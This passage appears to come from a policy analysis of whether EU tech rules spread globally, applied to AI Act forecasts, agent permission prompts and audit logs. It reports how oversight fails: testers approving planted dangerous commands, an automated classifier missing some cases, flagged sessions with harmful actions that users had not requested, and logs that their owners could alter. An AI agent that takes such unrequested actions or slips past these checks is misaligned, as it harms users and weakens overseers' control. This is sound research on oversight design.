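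Comparing D and G accounts for all four settled cases in which firms stayed in the market. Apple would have paid a lot to keep two ports and gained little from doing so. Confining the locks to the places that required them would have cost firms little, but they had nothing to gain from it. For banners and choice screens, checking a user's country cost less than the revenue at stake in other countries.

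Apple withheld Siri AI from the EU, apparently because it judged that complying (C) would cost more than the profit it would lose by leaving out one feature there for a while (V). The cost of a separate version was not the reason, since Apple could have given rivals access only on EU iPhones.

Governments copied the EU's privacy law and its choice screens even though firms had mostly kept the resulting changes regional. There is little sign in these cases of Bradford's route from de facto to de jure spread, in which exporters lobby their own governments to adopt the stricter rule. Siegmann and Anderljung note that some large technology companies called for a federal US privacy law after the GDPR, but consider it unclear whether such lobbying would succeed.

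### Three awkward cases

Apple opened the iPhone's payment chip for contactless payments in countries where the EU's terms didn't apply, but it charges for access there. The feature spread without the EU's requirement of free access, so it only appears to contradict the comparison. A firm can lower G by changing the terms on which it offers a feature, and anyone who checks only whether the feature exists would overstate the rule's influence.

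The older Lightning iPhones pose the opposite problem. Apple briefly kept selling them outside the EU after the directive began to apply, which we would not expect if two ports were too expensive to maintain. But Apple had already designed and tooled those phones, so keeping them on sale cost little. D is therefore high when a firm must develop a second version and low when it already has one. A rule is more likely to produce one worldwide version if it takes effect when firms are designing a replacement.

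Open-source age fields fit this comparison least well. With a high D and no profit at stake, volunteer projects should have chosen either a single worldwide version or a ban on Californian users, and MidnightBSD tried both. But GrapheneOS refused to collect ages, and larger suppliers waited. The comparison omits refusing to comply and waiting for the rule to change, which are both attractive to a project with little money to lose.

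### The limits of seven cases

Seven hand-picked cases can't show how often regional rules spread. These are well-known rules that changed a product or caused a public dispute. A rule that firms ignored, or quietly complied with by adding a sticker, would be less likely to be included. The cases also overlap, since Apple and Google each feature in most of them. For example, Apple's system for switching features on by country lowered D in several cases.

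It's also easy to fit two amounts, each rated roughly as high or low, to a handful of outcomes. Some of the ratings may even depend on the outcome, since we may assume a firm lost little by offering a feature everywhere because it chose to do so. A fairer test would estimate D and G for every technical rule that the EU passed over several years, before anyone knew what firms would do.

The Android order allows a small test of this kind. If the comparison is right, after August 2027 Google will give rivals wider access to on-device models than to wake words or screen automation. If Google instead opens screen automation worldwide for free, either the estimate of G or the comparison is wrong.

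It is harder to work out what firms would have done without the rule. Apple had moved iPads to USB-C before the EU's directive and had released its anti-theft lock before either state law. A firm that loses little by offering a feature everywhere has little reason to resist a rule requiring it, and may have been planning the feature already. As a result, it is often hardest to prove the influence of the rules that spread most easily.

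### The forecasts for the EU's AI Act

Researchers who study the AI Act disagree about the same question. The Act bans a few uses of AI and requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. When the Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung cited an estimate that such systems made up 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market.

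They expected the clearest spread in medical devices. Manufacturers usually sell one device worldwide, and changing it can force them to repeat the studies that prove it safe and effective. They expected less spread in credit scoring and government uses, because those markets are mostly national or regional.

They also saw that one of the Act's requirements could prevent spread. If the EU required firms to train high-risk systems on European data, each firm would need a European model and would have little reason to sell it in Brazil. Firms normally keep a single version when splitting a product early in development is expensive, but not when a rule requires something specific to one region.

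Alex Engler, a fellow at the US think tank Brookings, agreed about manufactured goods but expected a more limited effect overall. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, he argues that code is much easier to vary than a production line, so whether a company applies the EU's rules worldwide depends on how closely its system connects users in different countries. LinkedIn's algorithms for recommending job candidates learn from a worldwide network, so the company would struggle to confine changes to Europe. But a firm that sells hiring software often builds a separate model for each job opening, as Engler pointed out in a November 2022 debate with Anderljung. It can apply the Act's rules to the European openings alone.

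Engler also distinguished between duties that apply to the same system. A developer might keep logs everywhere, because it can reuse the logging code cheaply and may find the records useful. Human oversight costs money for every system, so he thought many firms would not provide it outside the EU.

Anderljung suggested in the debate that he and Engler might agree on the substance and differ only in how they summed it up, but they did disagree about chatbots. Engler thought most websites would tell visitors everywhere that they were talking to an AI, because a second chatbot for Europeans would not be worth the trouble. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a weaker effect, because companies could add the notice for European users late in development.

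The evidence on cookies favours Siegmann and Anderljung on this point. Engler cited consent banners as a rule that websites had adopted worldwide, but later measurements showed that many sites display them mainly to Europeans. Still, a chatbot notice costs a site far less than lost tracking does, and sites may show it to everyone because they gain nothing by hiding it.

### What would spread, and who would choose it

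The legal scholars Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, also expected the AI Act to have a limited spread, mainly for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They worried that it would export weak protection for fundamental rights. The EU has no general power to legislate on those rights, so it based the Act on its power to regulate the single market and borrowed the methods of product-safety law, which treats risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity.

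This works for a device that may overheat, but less well for harms that are hard to measure or build up gradually. Suppose a hiring tool slightly lowers the scores of older applicants. One rejection may look trivial, but if 50 employers using the same tool reject an applicant, the harm is serious. Almada and Radu fear that firms everywhere will treat compliance with the Act as sufficient and miss such harms until they occur.

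Almada and Radu's argument is strongest where the Act would replace better protection. In a country with no AI rules, a product-safety standard that misses some harms may still be an improvement. They accept that other governments, which mostly don't share the EU's legal limits, could add rules on rights.

So far, few governments have copied the EU AI Act, according to CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*. It cites the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who gives as one reason that the Act combines safety audits, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one complicated law. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) found signs of the Act's influence in Colorado's AI law and a Brazilian bill, while South Korea's law and Japan's bill put more weight on innovation. It adds that many countries lack the expertise to apply the Act's rules, and that some legislators may avoid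 following the EU on principle. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the effect as less apparent for AI than it was for online shops and social media.

ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* objects to the spread itself, calling it "regulatory imperialism" because governments adopt EU rules under economic pressure and have no voice in writing them. Kenya, for example, modelled its data protection law on the GDPR with EU support, but when ITIF wrote, the Commission had still not judged the country's data protection adequate for free data transfers from the EU.

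The complaint about consent has merit. It applies to de facto spread too, since people outside the EU can't vote on a rule that changes their phones. But de jure spread at least requires a government to pass its own law, even if trade pressure influences that decision. ITIF's evidence on costs is weaker. It cites a study that attributes a 9.1% fall in South Africa's output between 2013 and 2018 to restrictions on data flows, but the GDPR took effect only in 2018.

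### What company disclosures show

The broadest data on firms come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined the AI disclosures of almost 3,000 companies. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 13% had a formal AI governance framework. Of those, 53% cited the AI Act, and 47% of the companies citing it had their headquarters outside the EU.

The last figure has attracted the most attention, but it describes a small group. Of the 2,973 companies, 13% is about 386. About 205 of those cite the Act, and roughly 96 of the 205 are based outside the EU, or about 3% of the sample. American companies make up 35% of this group, the largest share of any country, and nearly 40% of the group are information technology firms. This fits the idea that the Act most influences firms with large European sales. The Foundation describes the effect as "not yet broad-based".

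The Act binds foreign firms whose AI systems people use in the EU, as Hajdari's article explains, although it opens by describing these non-EU companies as having no legal obligation to follow the Act. The legal scholar Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes this extraterritorial reach from voluntary adoption. A Californian firm that cites the Act may only be preparing to obey it in Europe. Likewise, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned with parts of the EU's code of practice for AI, which the Foundation attributes to their wish to keep access to the European market.

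The disclosures also contain little information about how the companies run their AI systems. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) notes that companies mention policies and committees more often than working controls. Only 12.4% of the whole sample report a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. According to Hajdari, nearly half of these companies haven't worked out how the oversight operates in practice.

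Non-EU companies that cite the Act do better than EU companies on board oversight and on having a clear AI plan. This could be an effect of the Act, but it could also reflect the kind of company that cites it. A large American software firm probably has more lawyers and AI specialists than an average European manufacturer.

*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that global firms may find separate governance systems too complex and risky to run. That is plausible for internal policies, which a firm can write once and apply to every office, but its products could still differ between countries. A company could cite the Act in a global policy and still provide human review only to European customers, while another could keep the same logs in every country without ever mentioning the Act.

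The disclosures can therefore miss real spread as well as exaggerate it. To find out which products have changed, researchers would have to compare them directly, as they did with cookie banners, by using the same AI system from Paris and from Ohio. This would show only what the user sees, and checking logs or human review would require access to the company's own systems.

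## Permission prompts in AI agents

Humans usually oversee AI agents through permission prompts. How far a regional rule on these prompts would spread depends on which part of the agent must request permission and how often.

### Where a grocery order can pause

Suppose a user tells an agent to order their usual groceries. The order can stop for approval in five places:

1. The model may ask a question, such as which of the last three orders counts as usual. Its developer can train it to do this, or the harness can send it an instruction to do so.
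2. The harness can show a prompt before it runs a tool call, such as opening the supermarket's site, adding milk to the basket or paying.
3. The operating system can ask whether the agent may control the supermarket's app, or make the user unlock the phone before an action goes through.
4. The supermarket's server can pause the request and ask for more information, using the protocol that links it to the agent.
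5. The bank can ask the user to confirm the payment in its own app.

A question from the model is the weakest check, because nothing stops the order if the model fails to ask. With a harness prompt, ordinary code holds the tool call until the user answers. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends fixed rules of this kind over written instructions to the model, especially for riskier actions.

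The agent may communicate with the supermarket through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers actions, gives the example of one tool that creates a shopping basket and another that adds an item. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that the app show the user what it is about to send. But it doesn't require any particular interface, and developers may depart from its recommendations for good reason. An agent that never asks for permission can therefore still follow the protocol.

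The supermarket can also use the protocol to ask the user its own question. When the harness sends the request to place the order, the supermarket's server replies with a form, perhaps showing the total and the delivery time. The harness shows the user the form and repeats the request with the answer. The supermarket has to trust that the harness asked a person. Services can now also show their own interactive pages inside an agent, and Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that anything a user does there goes through the same consent path as a direct tool call.

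### What current products do

Google's Gemini can fill a basket in the background on some Android phones, but the user places the order (Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*). If the user doesn't, the items may stay in the basket. Gemini is also meant to ask before it messages a driver or changes a delivery address. In the desktop browser, the user first approves a plan, and Gemini may hand the task back for payment (Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*).

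OpenAI lets its agent go further. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, asks before it opens a new website, unless the user changes the setting. Payments need separate approval, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, so a user who has allowed the supermarket's site still has to confirm the order in the chat. If the supermarket has an app connected to ChatGPT, the user can choose a permission level for it, from asking every time to allowing everything. The account-wide menu doesn't offer the option to allow everything, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*.

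Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases and permanent deletions among the actions that the browser agent may not take in any permission mode. For other actions, the newer version of the agent's side panel uses an automated safety check by default instead of asking the user each time.

Apple leaves much of the decision about when to ask to the operating system. The system asks the user to confirm or to unlock the device when it rates an action as risky, according to a reply in *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. In another thread, *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, an Apple engineer says Siri AI may confirm some actions, such as deletions, without the developer's help. Developers can also add a confirmation with a single call, which Apple's *requestConfirmation()* documentation recommends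 before any destructive or unsafe work. Crosley writes in *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection* that developers can tighten the system's rule on unlocking but not loosen it.

Microsoft began more cautiously. It previewed Copilot Actions, its Windows agent, in October 2025 with the feature off by default, and gave the agent its own account and a separate workspace (Microsoft, 2025). Users could also require approval for sensitive or important actions, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows 11 Receives Agentic AI Updates*.

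| Product | Default before ordinary actions | At the payment step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Android | Asks for permission at first use, and sometimes to confirm a plan | User places the order |
| Gemini in Chrome | User approves a plan | May hand the task back to the user |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Asks before each new website | Asks for confirmation in the chat |
| Claude in Chrome (newer side panel) | Automated check reviews each action | Claude may not buy |
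| Siri AI | System asks when it rates an action as risky | Depends on the risk rating and the app |
| Copilot Actions (2025 preview) | Off until the user turns it on | User can require approval |

These companies vary where an agent is available, but their help pages don't describe a different prompt for any country. Google offers the Android feature only in the US and Korea. It extended Gemini Spark, an agent for longer tasks, to more than 160 additional countries, but first let it use the Chrome browser in the US (Google's *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*). OpenAI limits the cloud browser to "supported regions", and Apple doesn't offer Siri AI on iPhones in the EU. When Google brought Gemini in Chrome to the UK, it described the same kind of confirmation before sensitive actions as elsewhere.

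### The cost of asking differently in one region

A firm that wanted its agent to ask for permission more often in the EU would face very different costs depending on the layer where it made the change. These ratings are estimates.

| Where the request for approval comes from | What the firm changes for one region | Cost of the regional version (D) |
|---|---|---|
| The model, through training | Trains, tests and maintains a second model | High, and repeated with each new model |
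| The model, through an instruction | Adds a line to the text the harness sends | Very low, but the model may not always obey |
| The harness | Turns on a setting for accounts in the region | Low |
| The operating system | Adds the region to a list of countries | Low for Apple and Google |
| The protocol | Writes a second version of the standard | High, but products can vary without it |
| An open-source harness | Ships a separate regional edition | High for the project, low for a company running it |

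Suppose a developer had trained its model to stop before every purchase and wanted to remove that behaviour outside the EU. Retraining would split the product early in development, requiring another round of training and a second set of safety tests, since changing one behaviour can affect others. Instructing the model not to stop avoids most of that work, so varying a trained behaviour by region takes a lot of extra work only when an instruction can't reliably override it.

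A regulator that wants a dependable permission prompt is likely to prefer one enforced by code in the harness. A rule applied there is also easier to confine to one region. The harness already has access to the account's settings and perhaps its country, so the firm needs to add only a condition, a few tests and a paragraph in its help pages. Apple and Google have similar switches in their operating systems, though using them would require app developers to test their apps with both sets of prompts.

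The Model Context Protocol (MCP) works differently because its value comes from everyone using the same version. If its maintainers changed "should" to "must" in the advice on confirmations, developers everywhere would see the stricter wording. But the maintainers don't have to follow any one government's preferences, and a firm could call its product compatible without showing the prompt to anyone. A change in the standard would probably lead more products to support confirmation prompts, but firms would be less certain to show them.

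Open-source harnesses separate the two in a similar way. Agno's *Enforce human approval for MCP tool calls* (2026) describes a setting in Agno, an open-source framework for building agents, that lets a developer name the tools that need confirmation. Turning it on requires no code changes. A company that runs Agno for customers in Paris and Ohio could set it for Paris alone. A European edition would be as hard for the Agno project to maintain as for a Linux distribution, but the project could give everyone the setting and let them choose whether to use it.

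### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. It also reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

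A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice a bad request. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if a tester approved it.

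Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the check had allowed. Their refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic used these results to justify changing its own product. The testers were also reviewing code that wasn't theirs, and people may look harder when their own files are at risk. But real users' settings are consistent with the results. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of the rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips approvals altogether.

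Users seem to pay more attention to some requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because a plan is easier to read than a line of code and people also reject plans when they want something different.

### Asking less often

Anthropic responded by making automated review the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. It works in steps:

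1. The user's own permission rules apply first, except for rules so broad that they would let any code through.
2. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, examines the tool call. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems.
3. If it finds nothing wrong, the action goes ahead without a prompt.
4. If it blocks the action, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user.
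5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval.

The classifier makes mistakes too. It still missed 7% after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with deliberately difficult cases and Anthropic strengthened it. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those using automated review contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those using manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

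Other firms still ask the user for approval, but for fewer actions. The Chinese company Tencent lets its coding agent, CodeBuddy, read files without approval, according to IMDA. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent. When a command is complicated, CodeBuddy explains it in plain language. It can also ask again if a command resembles one the user has already allowed but looks riskier. ChatGPT's cloud browser has an optional setting that checks each web address and asks the user only if the address seems unsafe.

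An agent buying 20 grocery items could ask for approval once, on a screen showing the items, the total, the address and the delivery time. That gives the user everything needed to spot a mistake. If the agent asked before adding each item instead, the user wouldn't see a wrong total until the end.

### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires firms to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, though this duty doesn't apply yet. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. It doesn't require a prompt before each action. It generally requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a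 database.

An agent that buys groceries is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that shortlists job applicants probably would. A firm using a hiring agent could meet Article 14 by giving a reviewer a clear explanation of each ranking and a way to overrule it. X0PA, a recruitment software company described in the Singapore framework, already keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection. Other EU law covers the grocery agent's payments. Banks must verify online payments with two factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, with exceptions for some small or recurring ones.

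Singapore's framework is guidance, not law, but it is more specific about agents. It suggests human approval in four situations:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare.
- Irreversible actions, such as making payments, sending messages or permanently deleting data.
- Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database that the task doesn't need.
- Limits that the user sets, such as asking about purchases above a certain amount.

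IMDA also accepts that people can't watch every agent continuously. It recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and checks on whether reviewers are still paying attention. Reviewers who rarely reject anything or answer very quickly may be approving by reflex. A low rejection rate could also mean that the agent makes few mistakes, so a firm can learn more by planting an error and seeing whether reviewers catch it.

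China's personal information law requires separate consent for handling sensitive data, such as financial accounts or a person's movements, and for passing personal data to another company. A phone agent in China may therefore have to ask a shopper specifically before sending their address to a supermarket, unless another legal ground covers the transfer. The EU's order on Android also concerns consent to an assistant's access, not approval of each purchase.

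### Two prompts in the cost comparison

Suppose a region required agents to ask before every action. An order for 20 items might take 43 actions: searching for each item and adding it to the basket, plus opening the site, choosing a delivery time and paying. If each prompt took four seconds, the user would spend almost three minutes approving an order they could perhaps have repeated by hand in one minute.

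In an invented example, a firm has 3 million users in the region and 10 million elsewhere, and earns $100 a year from each, so V is $300 million. If 8% of users gave up the agent because of the prompts, the firm would lose $24 million in the region and $80 million elsewhere. Adding the $1 million cost of building the feature makes C $25 million, while G is $80 million. A regional switch costs $2 million, including extra testing and support.

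An agent that asked for permission only before payments and deletions would interrupt the same order once. Suppose that outside the region this prompt annoys some users, costing $1 million, but prevents $3 million in wrong orders and refunds. G is then minus $2 million. The region has three-tenths as many users, so the prompt saves a net $0.6 million there. Building it costs $1 million, so C is $0.4 million.

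| Rule (invented amounts, $ million) | One worldwide version (C + G) | Two versions (C + D) | Withholding (V) | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every action | 25 + 80 = 105 | 25 + 2 = 27 | 300 | Two versions |
| Ask before payments and deletions | 0.4 − 2 = −1.6 | 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 | 300 | One worldwide version |

The prompt before every action would stay regional, because even if only 1% of users elsewhere gave up the agent, G would be $10 million, five times the cost of the switch. Anthropic's change of default suggests that firms see frequent prompts as a drawback, since the company expects users to get more work done without them.

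The payment prompt spreads in this example, but the firm would benefit from adding it even without a law. According to their help pages, Google and OpenAI already ask users to complete or confirm payments, so a rule would matter mainly if firms later wanted to drop the prompt.

Firms may well want to let agents make purchases without a prompt. In June 2026 Visa built its payment network into ChatGPT so that the chatbot could shop and pay by itself, and Fortune (2026) listed groceries among the expected uses. Suppose that purchases without a prompt brought the firm an extra $10 million a year outside the region and $3 million inside it. For a rule requiring the prompt, G would then be $10 million and C would be $4 million, including the cost of building the prompt. One worldwide version would cost $14 million and two versions would cost $6 million, so the firm would keep the prompt only where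 the law required it.

Europe's two-factor check on payments suggests that a regional rule requiring payment prompts may not spread. American law has no general equivalent, and many American shops still accept cards online without the extra step, partly because it loses them some sales. A payment prompt in an agent takes less effort than a bank's check, so G should be smaller, but it could still exceed the cost of a switch. Prompts before deletions are more likely to spread, because firms earn no commission on deletions.

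### If people approve by habit

A prompt could spread worldwide and still protect few people. Evidence from Claude Code suggests that a rule requiring agents to ask before every action would protect users least on the actions that matter most. In the grocery order, the payment request comes last, after 42 others, when the user has had the most practice at tapping "allow". People have already learned to do something similar with consent banners.

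A law that required a person to approve every command could also block a better safeguard, because a firm could add an automated check but couldn't let it replace the prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, prompts and the check together would have stopped 943 of 1,053 dangerous commands, only 6 more than the check alone. Users would have to answer every routine request for that small gain.

Prompts can also shift blame to users. Google tells people that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including mistaken purchases. A user who has tapped "confirm" will find it harder to argue that the agent got the order wrong, even if the screen was unclear, so a firm may welcome a prompt that does little for safety.

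The case for a prompt is stronger for payments than for commands. A classifier can recognise a command that would wipe a disk, but only the user can say whether an order is the one they wanted, or whether they will be home on Thursday to receive it. Asking once also avoids the long run of requests that wears people down, and a total and an address are easier to judge than a line of code.

Prompting users less often isn't enough by itself, though. The testers still approved about five in six of the dangerous commands early in their sessions, before they had seen many prompts. A firm could test whether a payment prompt works better by occasionally showing volunteers an order with ten times the usual amount of milk or a changed address, and counting how many notice before the order goes through. Google's approach of making users place the order themselves may do better on this test because it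 takes more than one tap.

A regulator could require firms to show that their agent stops a given share of planted errors, and let them choose between a prompt, an automated check or both. This rule would be harder to enforce than one that requires a prompt, and firms would argue about what counts as an error. But it would leave them free to replace a prompt that people have stopped reading. If one region required a prompt by law and firms copied it everywhere, it would be difficult to remove, even after evidence showed that it didn't work.

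## Audit logs in AI agents

A permission prompt protects users only if they spot a mistake before approving it. An audit log can help even if nobody was paying attention, because a user, employer or investigator can use it to reconstruct what the agent did. Although the log can't stop an agent from placing a wrong order, it can help the customer get a refund.

The EU's AI Act will require logs for some agents from December 2027. The logging software will probably spread beyond the EU, but how long firms keep the logs will probably vary by region.

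### What one entry contains

Suppose an agent orders a user's groceries. For the final step, the harness could write an entry like this one, with invented values:

| Field | Example | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 March 2027, 18:42:07 UTC | Harness |
| User | Account 7731 | Harness |
| Agent identity | Shopping agent 4.2, plus the model's version | Harness |
| Tool called | The supermarket's "place order" function | Harness |
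| Inputs | 20 items, €64.10, home address, delivery on Friday at 18:00 | Harness |
| Result | Accepted, order 5518 | Supermarket's server |
| Approval | User tapped "confirm" at 18:42:03, after 9 seconds | Harness or operating system |

The harness can fill in most log fields itself, but it depends on the supermarket for the result. If the connection drops just after the supermarket accepts the order, the harness may record a failure and the agent may order again. Only the supermarket's records would then show two orders.

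The approval field is the most important one in a dispute, and firms can easily record it badly. If the log records only a "yes," it doesn't show whether the user saw the total or had allowed all purchases months earlier. A useful entry would include the text on the screen and how long the user looked at it. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so a log containing only their approvals would make those sessions look well supervised.

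*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs, which typically cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, aren't enough to comply with the AI Act where people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures in such work come from confusion about who is responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercised. For example, a hiring agent might rank 200 applicants correctly by its own criteria while the recruiter opens only the first ten profiles. An ordinary log would show no error. The legal argument is open to challenge because the Act doesn't list such events, but the paper is right that current logs miss these failures.

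### Where the entries go

The harness writes its entries wherever it runs, which may be a laptop or a cloud server. Copies can then go to several places:

| Place | Who controls it | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| User's device | User | The user can edit or lose it |
| Harness's working files | Whoever runs the harness | The firm may delete them after each session |
| Agent provider's server | Provider | The provider may be a party to the dispute |
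| Business customer's own system | Customer | It holds only what the agent exports |

Each system needs to record the same identifier for the task so that an investigator can connect the entries. Without it, the investigator has to match the supermarket's order to the agent's tool call by time and amount, which gets difficult if the agent placed several similar orders that evening.

A log is also weak evidence if its owner can quietly change it. One common protection uses a hash, a short code computed from a piece of text that changes if anyone alters a single character:

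1. The harness computes the hash of the first entry and stores it inside the second.
2. It computes the hash of the second entry, which now includes the first hash, and stores that inside the third.
3. If someone later edits the first entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the second.

Someone who controls the whole log could edit an entry and recompute every hash from that point on. The firm can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor.

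### What the AI Act requires

The Act separates the duty to build a log from the duty to keep it. It defines the provider as the firm that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer as the organisation that uses the system.

| Provision | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the high-risk system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
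| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

If a software company sells a hospital an agent that ranks job applicants, the company must keep any logs stored on its servers, and the hospital must keep any that the agent writes to the hospital's system. Banks and other financial institutions that provide high-risk systems keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires of them.

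The Act is vague about what to record. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the system must record events that help identify risks or substantial changes, support monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor its operation. The Act sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, where logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system checked, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

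A firm selling a hiring agent therefore has to decide for itself which events to log. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests logging each model output so that engineers can trace unwanted behaviour to the input that caused it and notice if results drift. It also recommends recording the data and training run that produced the model. None of this requires an entry for each tool call, although a provider would struggle to explain an agent's mistake without those entries.

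### When an agent counts as high-risk

Whether the EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk depends mainly on what the system is for, not on how independently it acts. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. The Act also covers AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

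An agent that books interviews at times the recruiter has chosen would probably be exempt from the logging rules, because the Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. An agent that scores applicants would not qualify, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people. If an employer connects a general office agent to its applications inbox and has it rank candidates, the employer may legally become the provider, and would then be responsible for logging in a system that another company built.

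The Act doesn't require people who use an agent privately to keep logs, because its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Someone who buys groceries with an agent may therefore have no log unless another law requires one or the provider chooses to offer it.

The logging duties were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay was partly meant to ensure that technical standards are ready before the duties begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

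### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, could bring logs to consumers. It sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems. If a product's risks call for it, the product must record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to data or functions, and users must be able to opt out.

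An agent installed on a phone or laptop would probably be covered whatever people use it for, while one that runs entirely on a website might not be. Because the requirement concerns security, a firm could comply by logging that the agent opened the user's contacts, even if it didn't record which items the agent bought. The Act also sets no period for keeping these records. But a firm that has built a security log can add the other fields at little extra cost.

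### The White House accord

In a voluntary accord signed on 29 September 2026, six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) promised the US government to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board.

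The published commitments don't mention logs. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to monitor the alignment of models and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor would probably need records of what the models did to check this, so the accord may lead the companies to log more.

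Those records would serve the companies and their auditors, but would not necessarily help customers. The accord's pledges are also voluntary, and it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

### Standards without a common format

To fill the gap that Article 12 leaves, standards bodies are preparing ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and EN 18229-1, a European standard that refers to it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the AI Act. Authorities should then presume that a firm following the European standard meets the matching legal requirement.

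Neither standard was final in June 2026. The international one had reached its last draft, and the European one had just gone out for comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, an older catalogue entry, gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the international standard. Publication then would leave firms less than six months before the duties begin.

The drafts specify more than the Act. *EU AI Act: AI system logging* (VDE, 2025) summarises the international draft for the German engineering association. Systems would log routine operation, automated checks and interventions by people. Entries would include the time, the component involved and details of any error, such as failed operations, retries and whether the system notified the user. User IDs would appear only "where privacy permits", and firms would keep logs long term only if they need them for legal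 or regulatory purposes.

But the draft offers a sample data model that firms can adapt, not a fixed structure, so two agents could both follow the standard and still produce logs that no single program can read. One might store "approved: yes" and the other the ID of the person who approved. This flexibility suits a standard that has to cover medical scanners as well as chatbots, but it makes the standard less useful to a customer who runs agents from several suppliers.

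### Building the log and keeping it

Storing audit logs costs very little. Suppose each entry takes one kilobyte and each grocery order has 43 entries. A service handling a million orders a day would write 43 gigabytes a day, or about 7.9 terabytes in six months. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing six months of logs would cost about $160 a month. If the service also saved a 200-kilobyte screenshot with each entry, the bill would rise to about $32,000 a month, which is still small for a business of that size.

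Building the log is mostly a one-time engineering cost. Removing it outside the EU would take only a switch in the harness (D in the earlier cost comparison), but the firm would gain nothing. Business customers want logs to find faults, satisfy their own auditors and settle disputes, so G, the profit lost by including logs elsewhere, is probably negative. This supports Siegmann and Anderljung's view that record-keeping was relatively likely to spread.

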